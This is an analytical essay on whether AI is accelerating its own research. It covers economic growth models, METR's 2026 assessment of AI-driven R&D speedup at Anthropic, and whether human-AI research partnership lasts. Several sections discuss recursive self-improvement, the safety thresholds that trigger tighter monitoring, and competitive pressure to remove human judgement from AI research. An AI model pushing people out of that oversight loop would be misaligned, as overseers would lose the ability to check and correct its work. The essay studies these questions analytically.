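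AI labour could therefore change the result in either direction. People take decades to grow up and train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow, so effort could rise much faster than 7% a year. But AI may only keep the old trends going. At that rate, effort has to grow about 33-fold every fifty years, and the number of human researchers cannot keep growing that fast. A thousand copies of the same system may also try the same ideas and use up the easy ones sooner. Measured research productivity would then fall sharply even as progress continued, because the formula divides the same growth by a much larger number of researchers.

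In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam describes a case in which the difficulty of designing smarter minds grows faster than the ability to design them. He supposes that designing a mind with intelligence N takes work proportional to N². If a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI can do twice the work, but this only lets it build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next successor gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking so fast that together they only double the first AI's intelligence.

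The ceiling in this example comes from assuming that each AI starts from scratch and works for the same length of time. If each one builds on all the earlier work instead, intelligence goes from 2 to 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6 times that of the team. It keeps rising without a ceiling, but only by a little less than twice the team's intelligence each time, which isn't an explosion. Naam took the exponent from an analogy with another computing problem, so his example shows what diminishing returns would do without showing that AI research has them.

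### Do growth curves level off?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, disputes the exponential trend itself. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows S-curves. His model is the *logistic* equation, where X is the size of something, M its ceiling and α its initial growth rate:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

As long as X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Near the ceiling, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

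Early on, nobody can tell an S-curve from an exponential. By the time the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% above it, and Modis takes this as the point where people can no longer confuse the two. The S-curve can then grow only about sevenfold more. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and found that growth seems to explode somewhere between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. From there, it can continue by a factor of 14 at most, which is too little for a singularity by the middle of the century.

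The calculation gives a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum. If growth still looks exponential, the ceiling must be at least about seven times the present level, but it could be a thousand times that level, in which case the S-curve and the exponential would now differ by only a tenth of a percent. Modis gets his upper limit by assuming that nothing seriously affects society before it reaches about 10% of its final size, just as rabbits can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of a tree's full height. It is not clear why this should be true of AI.

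Kurzweil's argument relies on new technologies starting new S-curves. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is some final limit, but Modis's argument depends on the height of the larger curve, which researchers can determine from the data only after growth has begun to slow.

His forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before it levelled off in the 2020s. Intel's Poulson, which he cited as evidence of a slowdown, came out in 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it was somewhat faster over the next decade than over the previous one, which included a deep recession.

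Modis's forecasts of milestones have held up better. In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that an exponential trend called for historic milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. This result depends on who picks the milestones, a weakness it shares with Kurzweil's charts. Modis's S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That is close to Hassabis's date for AGI, so the arrival of AGI in the early 2030s would not refute Modis, but what happened afterwards could.

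### Thorstad's objections in 2026

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He considers sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become harder to find, slow steps hold up the rest, physical resources run short, and exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess.

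Progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the last of these the most. Linear gains in a score can be worth much more than they seem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each additional point requires the same percentage improvement in software, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that each point also raises research effort by several percent. If that is roughly right, linear growth in the score means exponential growth in AI's usefulness for research. Algorithms have also improved, so progress has not depended on computing power alone.

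His point about ideas still holds, but the example of chips shows that it doesn't settle the matter. The outcome depends on whether effort can grow fast enough, and estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold. The objection about slow steps has held up best. AI systems write code far faster than people do, but they still have to wait for experiments, and the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model give opposite results on whether this would stop the feedback loop. Limits on energy and materials matter less in the first years of a loop that runs through software.

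Thorstad is still right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict a singularity. No one has observed AI progress sustaining its own acceleration. But the burden is lighter than when he wrote, because AI systems contributed little to AI research then, and researchers can now at least try to measure how those contributions feed back into AI progress.

### Signs in the economy

An economic singularity would have to show up in national statistics, whatever happened inside AI companies. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year, twice the rate in Clark's forecast for the United States.

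The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time for the whole economy. It measures how easily information can replace the other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. If it is below 1, better computers matter less and less, and growth falls back to the pace of the slowest input. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, computers and software make up a growing share of all inputs, and because they also help produce more computers and software, growth rises without limit.

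Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labor, and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth rises past the top of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

It takes so long because an elasticity of 1.25 is only slightly above 1. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital starts with a third of income, the ratio of its income to labour's has to rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. With an elasticity of 1.25, this ratio rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. With an elasticity of 2, it would have to grow by a factor of only 64.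 Because the required growth is so sensitive to the elasticity, a modest error in the elasticity can move the date by decades.

In the simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wage growth accelerates, reaching 200% a year in year 80. Wages rise because people still supply something that capital cannot fully replace.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data that end around 2014.

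| If a singularity is approaching | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, but 80% is about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Fell slowly relative to output from 1960 | Failed |
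| Information makes up more of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers recently fell | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains in computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Failed |

He ran a separate test on what consumers buy, using 89 categories of spending since 1929. If people spent a growing share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, overall growth would rise towards the growth rate of those goods. But the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

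Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His conclusion is convincing for the years he studied, and even the two tests that passed are weak evidence for a singularity, partly because some economists suspect that much of the rise in capital's share comes from housing or measurement error. But his data end before the AI systems that prompted the declarations of 2026, and his tests would give little early warning. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it takes off, and straight-line projections to 2100 would miss that acceleration. The company figures behind the 2026 declarations do not replace his tests, because the number of new firms or one company's revenue can jump without any change in national productivity.

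### Slow adoption

An early reader told Nordhaus that businesses need years or decades to learn how to use technologies such as steam and electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this point in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They divide progress into three stages, in which researchers invent AI methods, developers turn them into useful products, and people and organisations adopt them. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. A better AI model speeds up the first stage but may leave the others almost as slow.

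Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant. They also published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. So they disagree mainly about how soon strong AGI could come and whether institutions would still slow its use.

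Nordhaus similarly argued that steam and electricity made human workers more productive, whereas a singularity would replace the intelligence behind their work. When an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles, but when it needs none, output per pilot has no limit. He also considered the reply that people will have invented new tasks by the time AI masters today's jobs. This protects human work only as long as new tasks appear faster than machines learn them, and superintelligent machines might learn them faster than people can invent them.

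The rise in one-person firms is one sign that some adoption can bypass existing organisations, since a new firm has no old procedures to change. Hospitals, courts and power grids cannot start afresh so easily, and much of the economy depends on them.

Companies that develop AI face few of these delays in their own research. They can use a new model as soon as it works, often before anyone else, and many of its first users helped build it. Decades of slow adoption can therefore hold back the broad change that Clark and Stripe describe but do little to stop the feedback that Good described, which could begin among a few thousand employees.

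## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

A feedback loop inside an AI company could run for a long time before it affected national statistics, so the evidence has to come from the company itself. It would have to show that the company's models are improving faster than before and that AI is the cause, since a company can also speed up its research by hiring more people or buying more chips. For an intelligence explosion, the effect would also have to grow with each generation of models, because a single doubling of research speed would make progress faster but would not make it keep accelerating.

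Most published figures describe how much companies use AI, not whether AI is speeding up its own development. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but it wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." According to The Decoder, the company admitted that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even an accurate productivity figure would not show whether the models were improving faster.

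### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had much better data. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for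 its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most Anthropic employees gained access to them. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

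In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum contributor dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. A straight line on such an index already means exponential growth, so a line that becomes twice as steep means the doubling time has halved once.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public cannot see. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) wrongly treats these two examples as the limits of the true value, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* wrongly labels them a confidence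 interval. The only statistical interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies to the benchmark scores alone.

### How firm the doubling is

That interval covers possible errors in each model's score, Brinsa explains, but not the choice of models. It also leaves out uncertainty about how hard the test tasks are. If a test has many tasks of medium difficulty and only a few hard ones, a small gain in ability will raise the score a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the top, so the same scores can imply different gains in ability. When METR varied its assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

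The estimate also depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

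With the public models alone, thezvi concedes, one can still argue that the pace never changed and that Anthropic's scores simply jumped once, when it introduced Mythos, a model family that replaced Opus as its largest. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump. Both explanations could be partly right. When dprkay fitted the data with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, the fit was quite good, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one.

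This was an informal exercise with a graph, and METR had far more information, but it shows that the introduction of one larger model family may account for part of the 1.9. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased versions have the same dates as public models and suspects that they share their initial training with those models. If so, they are weaker confirmation than entirely separate models would be.

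METR gives several reasons why it might be overestimating the change. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. The index also favours tasks with results that are easy to check. An AI system may get much better at fixing a program that fails a test without getting much better at deciding which program is worth writing. But METR also reports that the index has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects grew.

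### How much of it AI causes

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the speedup by expanding its training computing power faster. Computing power still grew, and it contributed to progress in both periods. If it had supplied half of all progress before October 2025 and went on contributing at the same rate, everything else would have had to speed up threefold for the total to double. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends partly on computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

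METR thinks that input was mostly AI. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI contributes 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would progress 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. With the same share, AI would multiply the pace by only 1.2 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and by 2.1 if it were 3. These figures leave out any help AI already gave before October 2025.

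Hiring is the most obvious rival explanation, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. 80,000 Hours argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup but cannot explain why it has lasted. The growth model supports this for a single burst of hiring. If software normally triples every year and β is 0.5, a burst that doubles the pace leaves it only about 40% above the old rate a year later, because the research keeps getting harder. But a company that permanently hires at a faster rate can sustain a higher pace. METR had the headcount figures it needed to judge this, but readers of the public version mostly have to trust its judgment because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

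Employees report more dramatic gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Decoder reports that the median estimate in a March staff survey was only four times.

METR gives these answers very little weight. Employees voted in the Slack polls with emoji reactions, which takes almost no thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey on AI research for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to estimate such gains.

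Even a correct answer would describe one person's work, not the company's progress. One researcher told METR that staff once left some ideas untested because implementing one could take up to two days. Suppose an idea took two days to implement and the experiment then ran for eight. If AI makes the implementation 12 times as fast, the whole process takes a little over eight days instead of ten, which is only 22% faster. The researcher can use the saved time to prepare more experiments, but these will need more chips and may not produce anything useful.

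Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, tried to calculate researchers' total gain from the eightfold increase in code. A simple case shows why this is difficult. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result requires coding and other work in a fixed ratio. If coding now takes no time, they can produce twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. An eightfold increase must then mean that AI has also sped up the other work, that researchers have moved to projects that need more code, or that much of the code is useless. These possibilities have very different implications for research, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

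Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. There are some signs that this will soon change, including early autonomous work in parts of model training. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In the loop that METR describes, people therefore still choose the experiments and judge the results.

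### What the public cannot check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR warns that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and adds that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine the evidence.

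Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could give other companies a "roadmap". If the details would really help competitors, Anthropic at least believes it knows what caused the speedup. But its belief is no substitute for the evidence, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. News of fast progress may appeal to investors but not to regulators.

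Anthropic's earlier publications give some reason to want outside checks. In August the company publicly acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

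The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safety measures it needs as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if overall capabilities progress, or Anthropic expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that automation caused the change. 80,000 Hours explains that by the time the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

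Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

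Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration depends partly on which earlier rate of progress is used for comparison. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR uses the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in that period, a doubling since then may not meet the policy's threshold. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, not capabilities as a whole, as the policy does. Cotra's reading is reasonable if automation is the main cause and the earlier pace was typical, but METR is not certain of either.

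### A higher speed or a rising speed

Several histories could produce a doubled pace, and they would lead to very different futures. The table shows how many points an index gains after a change, assuming it had been rising by 15 points a year. In the third column, the index jumps by 15 points at once and then returns to the old pace. In the fourth, the pace doubles permanently. In the last, the pace starts at about 21 points a year and doubles every year.

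| Months since the change | Old pace | One jump | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 12.4 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 54.9 |
| 24 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

All three cases produce the same total gain after a year, and METR's data cover about one year since the change, so only the points in between can distinguish them. After six months, a jump is fairly easy to recognise because it puts the index 7.5 points higher than a doubled pace would. A doubled pace and a rising one differ by only 2.6 points at that stage. The two unreleased versions that dprkay compared with public models of the same date differed from them by 1.6 or 1.7 points, and the choice of assumptions about difficulty adds more uncertainty. The data therefore favour a lasting rise in speed over a jump alone, but they do not establish that the speed is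 still rising.

There are a few hints that AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and it believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown. Anthropic's published estimates have also risen. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and the Haiku 5.5 card then put it at 1.7. If the pace had changed only once, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same for new models. But the 1.5 was a minimum, and both figures lie within METR's statistical interval, so the increase may mean nothing.

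The Slack polls would not prove a self-sustaining acceleration even if taken literally. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that such an acceleration would require research effort to grow by 15% with each point on the index, or double every five points. At 29 points a year, research effort would have to double about every two months. Anthropic's employees reported that their productivity had doubled over a few months, which may be slightly too slow, and METR has good reasons to doubt that such answers measure research effort at all.

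Acceleration at one company also doesn't necessarily mean that the whole industry is accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar problem with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he had data for. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

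Measures of the best AI model in the world can suggest that progress is accelerating when a company with a faster trend takes the lead, even if no company's own progress has sped up. Combined revenue can mislead in the same way. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. METR avoided this problem by following only Anthropic, but its result may not apply to other companies.

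METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete in half its attempts. Length is measured by how long the tasks take a human. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and then began growing tenfold a year. The essay links this speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when this training takes up a sizable share of computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on the total. Once reinforcement learning uses half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

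METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. If experiments needed researchers and chips in a fixed ratio, AI assistance could hardly have caused most of a doubling, so METR's estimate, if correct, is evidence against such a strict limit at Anthropic's present scale. Chips could still become the limit once AI can supply far more research labour.

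### Forecasts from here

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends on how much progress each doubling of the pace requires. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress, measured at the old pace, in one year, and this doubles the pace again. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, each takes half as long as the last, and the pace grows hyperbolically. If each requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. If each requires four times as much, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, and the acceleration fades. A single doubling isn't enough to tell which case applies.

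Other forecasts rely on trends inside the companies. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of the year. thezvi reckons that progress is several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028 and claims "strong progress" towards it. This is a company's target, and a system may contribute to research long before it can replace researchers.

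The trend in the share of work that AI leads can be especially misleading as it approaches 100%, because the last few per cent may contain the decisions that are hardest to automate, such as which large training run to pay for. If so, the share could rise quickly to 90% and then stay there for years while people still set the pace.

Recently, however, forecasters have underestimated the speedup. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although a value of 1.3 would not surprise METR. These underestimates are a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, but they do not show what will happen after the next doubling.

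McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against its policy. New models will provide better evidence than another analysis of the same ones. By April 2027, 18 months after the pace changed, the constant and rising paces in the table would lead to scores about ten points apart, or four months of progress at the doubled pace. That gap should be large enough to see in the scores of a few new models.

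## Whether partnership between people and AI lasts

In the research METR observed at Anthropic, AI did a growing share of the work, but people still chose the experiments and judged the results. Some researchers want to keep this division of labour and believe people can. Others expect it to end once AI systems choose and judge as well as people do. Writers on both sides think machines will eventually surpass human ability, so they disagree mainly about whether people will still take part in work that AI could do without them.

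### Partnership as the aim

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought computers should make people better at solving complex problems. His 1962 report "Augmenting Human Intellect" treated a trained person and their language, methods and tools as a single system, and proposed improving the whole system at once. The computer was one part of it, and would do little for people who kept their old ways of working. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on screen, years before any of them reached ordinary offices.

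Engelbart also planned a feedback loop in which his researchers would use their tools to develop better ones, so each advance would help them produce the next. Good's intelligence explosion has the same form, but Engelbart's loop depends on people and can go no faster than they learn. Their place in it is therefore safe only as long as no loop without people makes faster progress.

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, applied a similar idea to AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They propose *co-improvement*, which means building AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing a problem to working out why an experiment failed. People should also learn from this and end up with abilities beyond today's, which Weston and Foerster call "co-superintelligence". They oppose the goal of *self-improvement*, in which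 AI systems take over their own development and people leave the process as soon as possible.

AI systems became good at programming partly because companies worked hard on that skill. Weston and Foerster make the fairly modest proposal that research collaboration get the same effort, with benchmarks that measure how well a system helps people do research and training data that improve its score.

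Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement would be faster as well as safer, because people and AI currently excel at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to do all the research alone. They point to breakthroughs such as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which combined new methods with a huge new set of labelled pictures. Each breakthrough took researchers much effort and led them into many dead ends, so anything that helps researchers should speed up the next one. This is a good argument for better research assistants, but Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares the two approaches, and the advantage in speed can last only while people contribute something that AI lacks. They expect AI to surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin", and successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

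Yet Weston and Foerster want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decision-making. People can be necessary because the work would fail without them, or because a rule requires their consent. For example, the law may still require a pilot on an airliner that can land itself. If Weston and Foerster's forecast is right, the work will no longer require people's skills, so only a rule could keep people necessary, and somebody would have to enforce it. Their safety argument supports such a rule, because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice that the research is going wrong, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. But the rule helps only if people understand what they are approving, and that becomes harder as AI becomes more capable than they are.

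### Partnership as an interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) expected partnership to be temporary. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree needs one species of insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree, so neither can reproduce or survive without the other. Licklider contrasted this with systems that engineers had hoped to automate completely, where people do whatever the machine still cannot and are present "more to help than to be helped". A programmer who spends the day correcting an AI system's mistakes may be closer to that situation than to symbiosis.

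In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, decide what counts as success and handle rare, unplanned events. Computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and do the routine work between decisions. He wanted computers to help formulate problems as well as solve them, because many problems are easier to work out by trial and error than to specify in advance. But he added that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

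To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought these years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

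The interim has now lasted more than six decades. The AI researcher Karpathy (2023) points out in *Licklider 1960* that the programs Licklider cited as signs of rapid progress turned out to be misleading. Licklider was wise to leave the interim's length open, and his experience is a reason not to announce the end of partnership too early, but it doesn't show how much of the interim is left. AI systems now propose hypotheses and solutions to mathematical problems, tasks Licklider assigned to people.

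In the spring and summer of 1957 he also tracked what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. One man's records from a few months are weak evidence about research in general, as he admitted, but it is still useful to ask how much faster he would have worked if a machine had done the preparation.

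### How the human part limits speed

Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a job and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the whole job used to take one day, the human part still takes 1 − f days and the AI part now takes f/s days. The job therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If AI does 80% of a one-day job ten times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast AI system, the 0.2 days of human work would remain, so the job could never be done more than 5 times as fast. With Licklider's 85%, the limit is about 6.7.

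| Share of the work AI takes over | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

If people have to do a fixed share of AI research at human speed, that share limits how much AI can speed up the research as a whole. If the share is 20%, better AI can make the research at most five times as fast, however strong the feedback between models. For an intelligence explosion, the human share would have to keep shrinking towards zero, because the limit doubles only when someone halves that share.

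Companies have a strong incentive to do that. In the 80% example, people account for a fifth of the time at first, but for 71% of it when AI is ten times as fast and 96% when AI is a hundred times as fast. At a hundred times, making the AI another ten times as fast would speed up the job by less than 4%, whereas halving the human part would almost double the speed. A competitor that removed people altogether would be 2.8 times as fast as a company that kept them if AI worked at ten times human speed, and 21 times as fast if it worked at a hundred times human speed. Keeping people in the process therefore puts a company further behind as AI improves. This is a serious difficulty for co-improvement, because companies that insist on human judgement at each step will have to compete with companies that don't.

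This argument assumes that AI judges as well as the people it replaces. If it doesn't, waiting for people may be worthwhile. The value of a human check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When AI can redo a piece of work in minutes, letting it fail and try again may be better than waiting for a person. A wrong decision does much more harm when it affects a training run that takes months, or when it can't be reversed. Competition will therefore probably remove people first from decisions where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, and last from those where an error does lasting damage.

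The formula also assumes that people and machines take turns on one unchanging project. A person can start on a second project while AI works on the first, and a company can run more projects by hiring more people, though no single project will finish any sooner. Faster tools also change what people attempt. Licklider admitted that he had chosen what to try "to an embarrassingly great extent" by whether the clerical work was feasible, so faster tools would have helped him ask better questions as well as answer them sooner.

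### Comparative advantage

Economists have an old argument that people would keep useful work even if AI were better at everything. It comes from trade theory, in which a country gains by specialising in the goods it gives up least to produce, even if another country can produce everything more efficiently.

Suppose an AI system can design 100 machine parts or inspect 200 in an hour, while a person can design one or inspect ten. The AI system is far faster at both, but in the time it takes to inspect one part, it could have designed half a part, while the person could have designed only a tenth of one. If the person inspects for an hour, that frees three minutes of the AI system's time, enough to design five more parts. If the person spent the hour designing instead, they would add only one part, so total output is higher when the person inspects.

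The argument is correct, but it guarantees less than people often assume. An hour of the inspector's work replaces three minutes of AI time, so nobody will pay more for it than those three minutes would cost. If the AI system costs $1,000 an hour, the inspector can earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $10, the limit is 50 cents. If the AI system then learns to inspect twice as fast without getting better at design, the inspector's hour replaces only a minute and a half, and the limit falls to 25 cents. If it gets better at design instead, an hour of its time is worth more parts, and so is an hour of the inspector's.

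The inspector could in principle refuse a bad wage and go back to designing one part an hour, as before AI. But that work requires a workshop, materials and energy, which the owners of AI systems may also want and can pay more for. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but in most places their work no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their feed and pasture.

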